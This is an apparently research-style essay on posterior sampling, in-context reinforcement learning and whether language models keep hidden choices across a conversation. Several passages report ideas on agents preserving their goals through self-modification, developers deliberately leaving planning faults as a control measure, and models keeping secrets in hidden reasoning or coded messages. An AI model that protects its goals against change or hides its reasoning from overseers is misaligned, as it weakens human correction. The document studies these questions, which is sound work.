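Weaker evidence would not overturn the agent's belief. Suppose that the policies step the intended way with probability 0.9, and that on reaching the end the agent gets one look that is right 99 times in 100. A look that shows no reward divides the odds that the reward is there by 99, but the agent's ten steps have already multiplied them by 9^10, about 3.5 billion, so it remains convinced that the reward is there. The effect was smaller in the bandit, where choosing the arm raised the odds in its favor by a factor of 6 on each losing pull and the loss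 lowered them by a factor of only 3.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows how a trained network could combine these kinds of evidence to reproduce PSRL. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) uses the type of network behind large language models. DPT learns a new task "in context", adapting to a record of past interactions in its input while its parameters stay fixed.

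For each of many training tasks, the researchers collect a record D of states, actions and rewards, pick another state, and train the network to predict the best action there. D usually doesn't identify the task with certainty, so the network learns a probability for each action, averaged over the tasks consistent with D. On a new task, they start with D empty, sample actions from the network's predictions and add each completed episode to D. On bandits, DPT matched Thompson sampling without being trained to explore.

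They prove in Theorem 1 that, for any record D, the network produces every sequence of states and actions in an episode with the same probability as posterior sampling does. The theorem assumes that the network has learned its training distribution perfectly. It also requires a change to the original method and a restriction on the data.

The change is that the network must condition on its own actions in the current episode. In the modified training, the input includes a list of states, each with the action that the best policy for the task would take there. In use, the network fills this list with the states it has visited and the actions it has taken. The weight of a task τ after h steps is then proportional to

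P(τ | D) × π*_τ(a_1 | s_1) × … × π*_τ(a_h | s_h)

where π*_τ is the best policy for τ. This is the "actions only" rule, starting from the weights that D supports. The list contains no rewards, and in training the researchers choose its states without regard to the task, so the network learns nothing about the task from the states alone. The proof goes through the episode step by step and uses the same cancellation as the factorisation.

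The network thus treats its own actions as if an expert who knew the task had chosen them. Ortega and colleagues warn against this, but here its only effect is to keep the network's later actions consistent with its earlier ones. When the episode ends, the list is emptied and the episode is added to D, where its actions no longer count as evidence.

For that to work, D must meet a condition that Lee and colleagues call compliance. Each action in D may depend on what came earlier in the record but not on hidden knowledge of the task. Random actions meet this condition, and so do those of a learning algorithm that sees only the record. A network trained on such data learns to judge the actions in D only by their results. Expert demonstrations violate the condition. Lee and colleagues found that a bandit network trained on records biased towards the best arm did better than the standard one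 on new records with the same bias. If such a network filled D with its own pulls, it could wrongly treat them as an expert's and keep pulling a wrong arm, like the conditioning agent in the five-armed bandit.

The original DPT has no list of current actions. Its record stays fixed for a whole episode, and it samples each action separately given the current state. It therefore follows the first rule in the table above, per-decision sampling with fixed weights. Lee and colleagues call this "a convenient approximation" to the version in the theorem. In bandits the two versions are the same, because each episode has only one decision.

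One of their test environments, Dark Room, shows how the two can differ. It is a 10-by-10 grid with one hidden goal, and an episode lasts 100 steps. In the training data, the best policy first moves up or down to the goal's row and then moves sideways. Suppose the record is empty and every square is equally likely to be the goal. If the rows are numbered from 0 at the bottom to 9 at the top, an ideal version of the original DPT goes up with probability (9 − y)/10 and down with probability y/10 when it is in row y. The further it is from the middle, the more likely it is to turn back, and in the long run it spends one step in 512 in the top row. After a step up from row 4, a network that conditions on its own actions gives no weight to goals in rows 0 to 4, so it never steps back down, and it goes directly to a single square.

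The original DPT still performed well in Dark Room. On goals absent from its training, it solved the tasks faster on average than algorithm distillation, which trains a network to imitate the progress of a learning algorithm. Each episode rules out the squares the agent has visited, and once the record contains the goal, no uncertainty about its location remains. Lee and colleagues left the gap between their theory and the practical method to future work.

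### What later work has done with the condition

Most of the later work on in-context reinforcement learning leaves out the condition on current actions or studies problems where it makes no difference. In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, a theoretical analysis, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) give the network a record that grows with every step, including those of the current episode. They prove that a network trained this way imitates the expert's action averaged over the environments that remain possible given the record. The algorithm that collected the training records could not see which environment it was in, so its actions cancel out of the average and only the observations affect it. With labels from the best policy, as in DPT, the network therefore learns the Bayesian control rule. It can change course as soon as it receives a new observation, but nothing makes it continue a course it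 has begun.

In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) replace the rewards in the record with judgements about which of two actions, or two whole episodes, is better. They attribute DPT's success to implicit posterior sampling and credit Lee and colleagues with proving this, but don't mention the condition. The network they define receives only the current state and the record, so their description is accurate for a single action. At the next step, the network samples again from the same posterior and may act on a different task. This matters little if the record already identifies the goal. Their trained networks generalised well to new goals, using records the researchers supplied in advance.

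Other recent work moves away from predicting the best action. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) trains the network to estimate each action's value from recorded rewards and transitions, because imitation works less well when the recorded actions are poor. An agent that took the action with the highest estimate would have no sample to keep or discard. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on different objectives can have similarly accurate posteriors and still make opposite decisions. The accuracy of a network's posterior therefore doesn't determine how it chooses actions.

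Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested whether DPT samples from a posterior in practice. They used only bandits, where the condition on current actions has no effect. A posterior sampler must respond identically to records that contain the same evidence, so in one test they took 5,000 records in each setting and either sorted the pulls by reward or replaced each arm's rewards with others of the same average. DPT's action probabilities changed systematically in every setting. When the researchers redesigned the network to ignore the order of the pulls, it still failed the test with replaced rewards.

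The other test checks the martingale property, which requires that imagining further data not change the network's prediction on average. Because DPT doesn't predict rewards, Chen and colleagues built two variants that do. The variant that predicts the best arm and its reward failed the test every time. The other, which learns to continue records of Thompson sampling, failed in all but two settings.

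The result for the first variant is weak evidence, because even an ideal version would fail. The network generates an imagined reward assuming the arm it picked is the best, then processes that reward as if it came from an arbitrary pull. In the five-armed bandit described earlier, if the network gave one arm a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.025 each, the first arm's weight would rise to about 0.907 on average after one imagined pull. The second variant doesn't have this mismatch, so its failures are more informative.

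With 5,000 samples, these tests can also detect differences too small to affect performance. In bandits with normally distributed rewards, the second variant lost barely more reward than Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues leave tasks with changing states to future work, and those are the tasks in which a network could fail to keep its draw.

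## Planning when a later draw may pick another goal

An agent that redraws its goal can choose badly even before its goal changes. The policy for each goal is normally chosen to do best if the agent follows it to the end of the episode. But some first moves are worth making only if the right second move follows, and an agent that draws again may not make that second move. The corridor doesn't have this problem, because an agent that has drawn L should step left whatever it draws next.

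Naive and foresighted samplers both draw a new goal from fixed weights before every decision. A naive sampler acts as if it will keep that goal for the rest of the episode. A foresighted sampler works out how it is likely to act after later draws, and chooses the action that best serves its current goal given that later behavior.

### Soup or bread

Suppose a kitchen robot has two decisions to make before dinner and two possible goals, serving soup and serving bread. It can start a dish from scratch with its first move and finish it with its second. A finished dish is worth 1 under the goal it serves, but a half-made dish is worth nothing, and there is no time to begin another. The robot can instead open a packet of either dish with its first move, which is worth 0.6 and needs no second move.

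If the goal the robot has just drawn has weight w, it will draw the same goal again with probability w. Starting from scratch is therefore worth

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w

The naive robot values it at 1 and always starts from scratch. The foresighted robot does so only if w is above 0.6.

| First draw | Weight | Naive robot | Value | Foresighted robot | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
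| Either dish | 0.5 | From scratch | 0.5 | Packet | 0.6 |
| Soup | 0.9 | From scratch | 0.9 | From scratch | 0.9 |
| Bread | 0.1 | From scratch | 0.1 | Packet | 0.6 |

If each robot is scored on the goal it drew first and the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the naive robot averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the foresighted robot averages 0.87. A robot that kept its first goal would always score 1, whatever the weights.

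Foresight helps the robot avoid starting dishes it won't finish, but it also makes the robot attempt fewer dishes. If a dish needs n more moves and any change of goal ruins it, starting it is worth only w^n, where w is the goal's weight. At a weight of 0.9, a foresighted robot will start a dish that needs four more moves but not one that needs five. At a weight of 0.99, the limit is 50 moves.

A foresighted robot would also give up some value to keep the goal it has drawn. With equal weights, keeping the goal raises the value of the evening from 0.6 to 1, so the robot would give up as much as 0.4. With unequal weights, it would give up as much as 0.1 if it has drawn soup and 0.4 if it has drawn bread, because bread is the less probable goal and a later draw is more likely to replace it.

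In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) make almost the same distinction for agents that can rewrite their own policies or goals. An "ignorant" agent plans as if its present policy will choose all its later actions, while a "realistic" agent predicts what its future policy will do but judges the results by its current goal. They prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent to rewriting itself, so it may harm itself by accident, while a realistic agent makes only changes that leave its actions just as good by its original goal.

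In their model, an agent's goal changes because of its own actions, whereas a sampler's goal changes by chance. The incentive is similar, though. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may remove an exploration method such as Thompson sampling from itself, because exploring usually lowers its expected utility. By the same reasoning, a sampler that plans ahead and could edit its own program would stop redrawing its goal.

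People also have to decide how far to plan around their own later choices. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White (2020) argues that imperfect agents should account for the ways they are likely to go wrong, even when they would freely choose to do so.

### Which kind of sampler learning produces

An agent that learns by trial and error may become naive or foresighted depending on how it estimates the value of an action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) gives an example with a gold coin worth 50 and a flask of whisky. If the agent drinks the whisky, most of its later moves are random. Q-learning values each action as if the best available actions will follow, so an agent trained with it ignores this randomness and expects to walk straight to the gold. An agent trained with Sarsa learns that drinking leads to poor results, because Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next.

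Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalise this to any process that replaces the actions an agent has chosen. They prove that Q-learning aims for the policy that would be best if no actions were replaced, and that Sarsa's estimates for a given policy match what really happens. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had attributed the difference to Sarsa being "on-policy", which means it evaluates the policy the agent is using. Langlois and Everitt show that this can't be the whole explanation, because a version of Sarsa that samples the next action from the agent's intended policy is also on-policy, yet it ignores replacements just as Q-learning does.

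Redrawing a goal fits this description. When the robot plans to make soup, a draw of bread replaces its intended second move in a fraction 1 − w of episodes. If the robot learned the value of each action for making soup while its policy for bread stayed fixed, Q-learning should therefore make it naive and Sarsa should make it foresighted. This is an inference, since Langlois and Everitt did not study agents with several goals.

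### The three-cards game

A naive sampler is too optimistic about its own later actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* describes the opposite error, predictor-policy incoherence, in models that learn to predict agents and are then used as agents. Such a model trains on many players' records, each labeled with its result. To make the model play, a user sets the label to "success" and takes the action the model predicts.

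The paper's example is a game of three rounds in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Playing three diamonds always wins. If the first card is a heart, the player wins with probability ½ whatever follows. Any other sequence loses, so the best strategy is to play three diamonds.

Suppose that the players in the records chose at random. After a first diamond, they went on to play two more only a quarter of the time. Bayes' rule gives

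P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3

The model correctly predicts that only a third of winners began with a diamond, so when it plays, it chooses this opening, the best one, only a third of the time. It wins every game it opens with a diamond, because every recorded winner who did so played two more diamonds. It wins half of its other games, so its overall win rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × ½ = 2/3. Random players win 3/8 of their games.

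A larger model or more records of the same players would not help with this error, because the prediction is already perfect. They would not help with self-delusion either, but self-delusion comes from the model's past actions, while this error concerns who will choose its future actions.

The paper fixes this by retraining the model on its own games. In those games, a first diamond always wins, so when the user again asks for success, the odds of a diamond against a heart double from 1:2 to 1:1. They double again in every further round. The paper proves that repeating this leads to an optimal policy if the original players gave every action some probability in every situation.

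The researchers tested this on noughts and crosses with a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts actions from a record that includes the target result. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, set its target to a win against an opponent that moved at random, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scores 1 and a draw ½.

| Model | Score moving first | Score moving second |
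| --- | --- | --- |
| Not asked to win | 0.573 | 0.333 |
| Asked to win | 0.713 | 0.615 |
| Asked to win, retrained once | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| Asked to win, retrained twice | 0.833 | 0.683 |

The model improved even when moving second, although it always moved first in the games used for retraining. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from reducing incoherence, because listing every possible game once misrepresents how often a random opponent plays each move, and retraining would correct that too. When the model moved first, the paper's measure of incoherence, the gap between the model's predictions with and without the request to win, fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The researchers had expected play, but not coherence, to improve steadily. In a second experiment, in which a model had to open a padlock, retraining cut a measure of self-delusion from 1.39 to 0.18.

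The paper also suggests that developers might leave these faults in place on purpose, so that a powerful model would misjudge which long sequences of actions it could carry out.

### The mountain race

Karwowski and Douglas (2026) make the idea more precise in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*. They distinguish the action that leads to success if later choices follow the original players' habits from the action that leads to success if the model itself makes those choices. Asking a predictor for success gives the first action, but a good player needs the second.

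In their example, a runner chooses between a path through the forest and a faster one over a ridge, and each path forks. Both forest branches give a ¾ chance of success. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other ends in a chasm. A runner who chooses at random therefore has a ½ chance of success on the ridge and ¾ in the forest. A model that has learned from such runners and is asked for success takes the ridge with probability ½ / (½ + ¾) = 0.4. But once on the ridge, the model always takes the successful branch, so it would be certain to succeed if it chose the ridge.

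Karwowski and Douglas define incoherence by comparing a policy π with the policy that its own future success recommends. In each state s, the recommended policy takes action a with probability proportional to

P_π(success | s, a)^(1/δ)

where P_π is the probability of success if π makes all the later choices. The number δ is a temperature. At δ = 1, an action that succeeds twice as often gets twice the probability, and as δ approaches 0 the recommended policy takes only the best action. Incoherence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to the recommended policy over whole courses of action. This is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they are identical.

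At δ = 1, the runner's own prospects of 1 and ¾ imply choosing the ridge with probability 4/7, or 57 per cent. The table shows an ideal model over repeated retraining.

| Model | Takes the ridge | Succeeds | Incoherence at δ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for success | 40% | 85% | 0.059 |
| Retrained once | 47% | 87% | 0.021 |
| Retrained twice | 54% | 89% | 0.002 |
| Retrained three times | 61% | 90% | 0.003 |
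| Retrained five times | 74% | 93% | 0.059 |

Incoherence falls at first, then returns to its starting level, even though the runner succeeds more often after every round. It rises again because the policy becomes more decisive than it should be at a temperature of 1. Karwowski and Douglas saw the same fall and rise in their experiments. Their proof that incoherence vanishes covers only the case where the temperature goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. A coherent policy also need not be a good one. The policy that takes the ridge with probability 4/7 is perfectly coherent at δ = 1, but it fails in about one race in nine.

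Some of their other results hold in any environment with a fixed number of steps. Retraining never lowers the probability of success, and it converges to an optimal policy if the original policy gives every action a nonzero probability. Two results need deterministic dynamics, where an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. The first is a formula for how fast the policy improves. The second is that k rounds of asking for success and retraining give the same policy as asking the original model once, with each probability of success raised to the power k. This amounts to asking for a course of action that would succeed k times in a row. With random dynamics the policies can differ, though in the paper's counterexample the gap is tiny, a probability of 25/61 compared with 7/17.

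Karwowski and Douglas also measured incoherence in 140 small, randomly generated decision problems. Incoherence tended to be higher in problems where the action that looks best under random play is not optimal, with a correlation of 0.395. Laidlaw and others had earlier found that deep reinforcement learning tends to fail in such problems.

### A fixed goal and a changing one

In the card game and the race, the model is asked for the same goal, success, throughout, and it mispredicts how competently it will choose later. The kitchen robot can finish either dish, so it doesn't make that error, but it may mispredict which dish it will be trying to make.

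| Agent | Plans as if later actions come from | Later actions come from | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor asked for success | The players in its records | A model aiming for success | Too cautious |
| Naive sampler | The goal it has just drawn | A new draw | Too bold |
| Foresighted sampler | A new draw | A new draw | Correct estimate |

Correcting the estimate therefore has opposite effects in the two examples. The card player would begin with a diamond more often, while the kitchen robot with equal weights would stop cooking from scratch. The robot is right to be cautious as long as it keeps redrawing its goal, so better planning alone can't raise its score above 0.6.

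### Whether retraining would settle the goal

Retraining could also help the sampler by changing its later actions. Neither paper on incoherence studies a mixture of goals, so what follows is inference from their results.

Suppose the naive kitchen robot gives soup and bread equal weight, and a network learns from records of what the robot does. A user then asks the network for a successful dinner, where either finished dish counts as success. The robot's four possible sequences (soup then soup, soup then bread, bread then soup, and bread then bread) are equally likely, but only the first and last succeed. If the network can see or remember which dish it has begun, it will therefore start each dish half the time and always finish it. After a single round of training, it behaves like an agent that draws a goal once per episode.

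Both successful courses of action now work every time, so further retraining leaves them at one half each and does not settle on one dish for every dinner. The equivalence proved for deterministic dynamics implies that, in general, two courses of action with the same probability of success keep the same odds relative to each other however many rounds of retraining follow.

Unequal weights give the more likely goal an advantage. With weights of 0.9 for soup and 0.1 for bread, the robot makes soup from start to finish with probability 0.81 and bread with probability 0.01. Soup therefore makes up 0.81/0.82, or 98.8 per cent, of successful dinners, compared with 90 per cent if the goal were drawn once per episode. The gap widens with the number of steps, because a goal of weight w is drawn n times in a row with probability w^n. In the corridor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a network asked to reach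 either end would walk straight to the less likely end in 1.7 per cent of episodes, the same share as for the random walk.

Retraining pushes the network all the way to one goal only if the measure of success favours that goal. If the weights are equal but a finished loaf counts as success only nine times in ten, the odds of bread shrink by a tenth each time the user asks for success. Bread's share is 26 per cent after ten rounds and approaches zero as the rounds continue.

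The request for success is essential because a network that only learned to predict all the records would reproduce the robot's changes of goal. Conditioning on the network's own actions, as in the factorisation, would not help, because in these records the first move carries no information about the second.

Retraining helps the foresighted robot less. With equal weights, it always opens a packet, so its records contain no dish made from scratch. Retraining can't make an action more likely if its probability is zero, so the robot stays at 0.6. The naive robot finishes a dish only half the time before retraining, but those successes are enough for the network to learn to finish one every time.

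## Where the draw takes place in a trained network

The agents in the corridor and the kitchen had explicit goals, each with a probability. Nobody writes such a list into a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. (These are also called weights, but they are unrelated to the posterior weights w(g).) Many settings of the parameters fit the same training data but behave differently elsewhere, so we can define a posterior over whole networks. A trained language model also continues texts that many different people could have written, so we can define another posterior over the author or character it may be continuing.

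Training picks a network once, before anyone uses it, but that network can settle on a different character in every conversation. These two draws are easy to confuse because both involve uncertainty about what the system will pursue.

### One network out of many

Training usually starts from random parameters and improves them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in many small steps that each use a random batch of the data. A second run with different random numbers gives another network, which may fit the data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. If an agent is trained on CoinRun levels where the coin is always at the end, one run could in principle produce an agent that seeks the coin, and another run could produce one that seeks the end of the level.

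*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares how often training arrives at each function, meaning each pattern of outputs for given inputs, with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. The frequencies come from training standard networks many times, each time until they made no errors on the training data. The frequencies and probabilities correlated well, and the same tiny fraction of functions dominated both. The paper concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser".

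There was already a theoretical reason to expect some resemblance. Langevin dynamics, a process from physics that adds noise to a downhill drift, can draw samples from a posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that the equation for SGD is very similar. The two processes match if the noise from the random batches has the right overall strength, is equally strong in every direction, and stays the same as the parameters change.

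Real training need not meet those conditions. *MCMC* (2025), an overview of sampling methods, distinguishes ordinary SGD, which looks for the single setting with the lowest error, from a variant that deliberately adds noise to sample from the posterior. The 2020 finding is compatible with this distinction, because each run can move toward one setting while random starting points lead different runs to different settings. But the finding is a correlation, in networks where a few functions hold most of the posterior weight. It doesn't guarantee that a goal with a posterior weight of 1 per cent will turn up in 1 per cent of training runs.

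If the resemblance holds, a trained network is a single draw from the posterior, and every copy of the network shares it. PSRL draws again at the start of every episode, but this draw lasts until the developers retrain the network.

Developers can also train several networks and average their output probabilities. If the average gives each network a fixed weight, sampling from it is the same as picking a network at random, according to those weights, for each output, which is per-decision sampling. Suppose half the networks in the ensemble write lengths in metres and half in feet, regardless of the earlier entries in the record. A list of ten lengths will then almost always mix the two units. To behave like one network picked at the start, the ensemble has to update its weights based on its own outputs. After one entry in metres, only the metric networks would have any weight left.

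Fixed ensemble weights do less harm if the networks read the record and adapt to it, because this adaptation takes the place of updating the weights. For example, if every network continues in whatever unit it finds in the record, the first entry determines the unit of later entries.

### A character in every conversation

A language model gives probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word, based on the text so far. A program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The training text comes from many people, so a model that predicts it well must use clues about who is writing. An ideal predictor would average over the possible authors or characters, as the predictive distribution averages over goals. It would give each character c a weight w(c | text) based on the text so far.

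Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a chatbot to an improvising performer rather than an actor who has studied a part, because the chatbot starts with a range of possible characters and narrows it as the conversation goes on. They don't claim that the network contains a separate representation of each character.

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes how probable each character is when a conversation begins. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats each training example as evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. In one example, a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Someone who uses those names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century, so the training made such characters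 more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how completely this account explains the behaviour of AI assistants.

The model's input includes its own earlier words as well as the user's, and both shift the weights on the possible characters in the same way. The factorisation therefore predicts that an ideal model will behave as if it had drawn a character at the start and kept it. The same mechanism makes a model stick to its mistakes. In an example from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, a model that can't identify the author of a research paper guesses "Maxwell". That name is now in its input, so the model may treat it as evidence that Maxwell is the author and repeat the claim with growing confidence.

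The table compares the arrangements described so far.

| System | What is uncertain | When the draw happens | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single trained network | Which network training finds | During training | The whole deployment |
| Ensemble with fixed weights | Which network supplies the output | Before every output | One output |
| Ensemble that updates on its outputs | Which network supplies the outputs | Gradually, as outputs accumulate | As long as it keeps the record |
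| Language model that reads its own text | Which character is speaking | Gradually, as the text grows | As long as the text stays in its input |

In practice, a language model belongs in both the first row and the last. Training fixes the network, and therefore the probabilities of the characters. Each conversation then settles on a character, and how firmly depends on how much of the conversation the model still receives as input and how accurately it draws conclusions from it.

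### Beliefs inside the network

A network might predict well without computing anything like w(c | text). *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports a direct search for probabilities of this kind in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The researchers trained transformers only to predict the next symbol in sequences from a process with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a process would assign a probability to each hidden state and revise the probabilities after every symbol. For one process, called Mess3, the sets of probabilities the observer can reach form a fractal in a plane. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity after each symbol and found a projection of this activity onto a plane that closely reproduced the fractal.

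Large language models also appear to hold beliefs that they report poorly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. In games such as a form of poker, the internal beliefs recovered by probes were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated. The exception was the secret word in a game called Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a different kind of probe.

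In both studies, something other than the network determined the hidden fact, such as the state of the process or an opponent's card. The results suggest that a network can weigh evidence about a hidden cause, but they don't show that it can make a hidden choice of its own and keep to it.

### Twenty questions with no object

Shanahan and his co-authors separate those abilities using the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. They argue that a chatbot asked to think of an object makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, without first selecting an object. Each answer reduces the set of possible objects, and at the end the chatbot names one of those that remain.

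*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares this to physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions, in which the object emerges from the questions.

A language model makes no earlier choice because chance enters only when the program draws a token. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that everything the network computes between draws, including the intermediate results that the hardware stores to save time, depends only on its fixed parameters and the text it has received. If a model replies only "Done" when a user asks it to think of a number, every run of that conversation leaves it in the same state, so one run can't contain a hidden 3 and another a hidden 8. The draw takes place when a token that carries information about the number enters the text.

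A late choice can still produce answers with exactly the same probabilities as an early one. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 4 and the user asks whether it is above 2 and then whether it is 4. A player who draws a number at the start answers "yes" both times with probability ¼. A player with no number can answer "yes" to the first question with probability 2/4, since two of the four numbers fit, and then "yes" to the second with probability ½, since 3 and 4 remain. The product is also ¼, and every other sequence of answers is equally likely for both players. The same cancellation made a step-by-step program match an agent with a stored goal.

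Kocakir and Ugurdag checked this in simulations of Bulls and Cows, a game in which the host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and scores each guess by how many digits are in the right place and how many are correct but in the wrong place. They compared a host that picked a number at the start with one that scored each guess against a newly drawn number that fitted all the previous scores. Over 300 games each, the guesser needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

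Shanahan and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to ask the chatbot for its object, then return to that point in the conversation and have it reply again. A player who chose at the start would name the same object every time, but a chatbot that chooses late will sometimes name another one that fits its earlier answers equally well. Repeated agreement is weaker evidence of an early choice, because a model that strongly favours one object will name it in most replies even if it chooses late.

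### Think of a number

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a numerical test. They asked 17 models from 2024 and 2025 to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, and then asked in separate conversations whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a player picks number i with probability P(i) and answers honestly, the probability of a "yes" to "Is it i?" is P(i), so the ten probabilities must add up to 1.

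For 11 of the 17 models, the total was 0.05 or less. These models answered "no" to almost every number, although they had accepted that their number was one of the ten. The total was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.195 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The models that answered "yes" did so most often for 7. One version of GPT-4o answered "yes" to 7 in about 60 per cent of trials.

A total of 1 would not have shown that a model had chosen a number in advance, because a player who chooses late and says "yes" to each number with probability 1/10 also has a total of 1. The test detects models whose answers fit neither an early choice nor a well-calibrated late one. A total near 1 can also be a coincidence. The version of GPT-4o that favoured 7 had a total of 1.085 for ten numbers, but 2.18 for three numbers and 0.08 for twenty.

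Huang and colleagues also looked for contradictions within one conversation. They asked the model to think of one of 60 objects and answer up to 250 random comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. In 200 games, GPT-4o mini always contradicted itself, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5 per cent of games without a contradiction.

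Some of these failures have causes other than the model not having chosen an object. When the researchers told GPT-4o which object it had and gave it the correct order of the objects by weight, length and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5 per cent of games. Many of the contradictions in the original game may therefore be ordinary errors in comparing objects, so a contradiction alone does not show that the player had no object in mind.

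Kocakir and Ugurdag more recently tested ChatGPT's voice mode, on 26 November 2026. They played five games of Bulls and Cows in Turkish, each in a new chat, and calculated after every score which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted. The assistant claimed each time to have picked a number. In all five games, a score given between the fourth and seventh guesses left no possible number. In one game, the first six scores left only 73685, but when the researchers guessed it, the assistant replied that two digits were in the right place and the rest were wrong. At the end of four games, the assistant named a number that contradicted at least four of its own scores. In the other game, it said that it had forgotten its number.

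Until the contradiction, the scores narrowed down the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would, as one would expect if the model chooses its number late but draws unreliable conclusions from the earlier scores. Kocakir and Ugurdag compared the games with a simulated host that takes the earlier scores into account on only some turns. The simulation matched best when the host did this on about 30 per cent of turns. That figure is rough because it comes from only five games. A host that already had a number but scored guesses badly would also contradict itself. Small error rates add up in either case, and a simulated host that took the earlier scores into account on 95 per cent of turns still contradicted itself in 12 per cent of games.

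### Drift in a choice that was never made

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to track a model's secret choice during a guessing game. They gave the model ten numbers or ten objects, told it to select one secretly, and had another model ask it questions. After every answer, they copied the conversation and, in the copy only, asked which item the model had selected. GPT-4o's reply changed after 43 per cent of turns with numbers and 23 per cent with objects. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 100 and 12 per cent. Versions that reasoned before answering were not reliably more consistent.

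Luo and colleagues interpret this as a model failing to maintain its goal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the question shows only what the model favours after reading it, so it can't show that the model had already chosen. A changed reply isn't necessarily an error either, since a player who chooses late may name any item that fits the answers so far.

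Shkolnikov tested two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, under three conditions:

- The model received ten options, an instruction to choose one secretly, and an instruction to reply only "DONE". When asked later, its answers were spread over the ten options.
- The text stated that the model's secret choice was a particular option. The model then gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability, and when asked for the value behind the option's number, both models were right in all 160 cases.
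- The program drew an answer from the model's own probabilities and added it to the text. The model's later preference followed this answer in about 99 per cent of copies.

The drift that Luo and colleagues had reported almost disappeared when the text contained a choice. Shkolnikov concludes that these models can keep a secret choice, but that an instruction to choose doesn't create one. The third condition is a very small example of the factorisation, since all ten options are open before the draw and the model's own output leaves only one afterwards.

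Training can also make the replies steadier. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to keep its probabilities close to those it gave at the first question. The share of turns with a change fell from 37 to 14 per cent. But a model could get the same result by always favouring the same position in the list, so this doesn't show that it learned to choose and remember.

### What private notes change

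The network still needs somewhere to record its choice without showing it to the user. Shanahan and colleagues noted in 2023 that a hidden monologue would be enough, as would a coded message in the visible conversation.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model needs some form of private memory to keep a fixed secret. If two words fit everything in the public conversation, a model that sees only that conversation has the same answer probabilities whichever word is supposed to be the secret. If the words require different answers, it can't be right for both. A model without private memory could still play a consistent game by choosing the word late.

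The researchers tested models on Hangman and on a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, they made copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model for its secret. In each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the answers so far, including the one revealed. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed and had not given it away before the copies were made. Each pass rate below comes from 50 runs, with Hangman first and the medical exercise second.

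| Model | Public conversation only | Hidden reasoning kept | Short private notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% / 2% | 94% / 66% | 76% / 70% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% / 26% | 82% / 54% | 98% / 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% / 12% | 94% / 16% | 92% / 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% / 14% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 56% |

Even a model that chooses late and never contradicts itself within a single conversation would usually fail this test. If the five candidates are equally likely and the model decides separately in every copy, it confirms the revealed one with probability 1/5 and rejects the other four with probability (4/5)⁴. It would therefore pass about 8 per cent of the time, close to the rate for models without private memory at Hangman.

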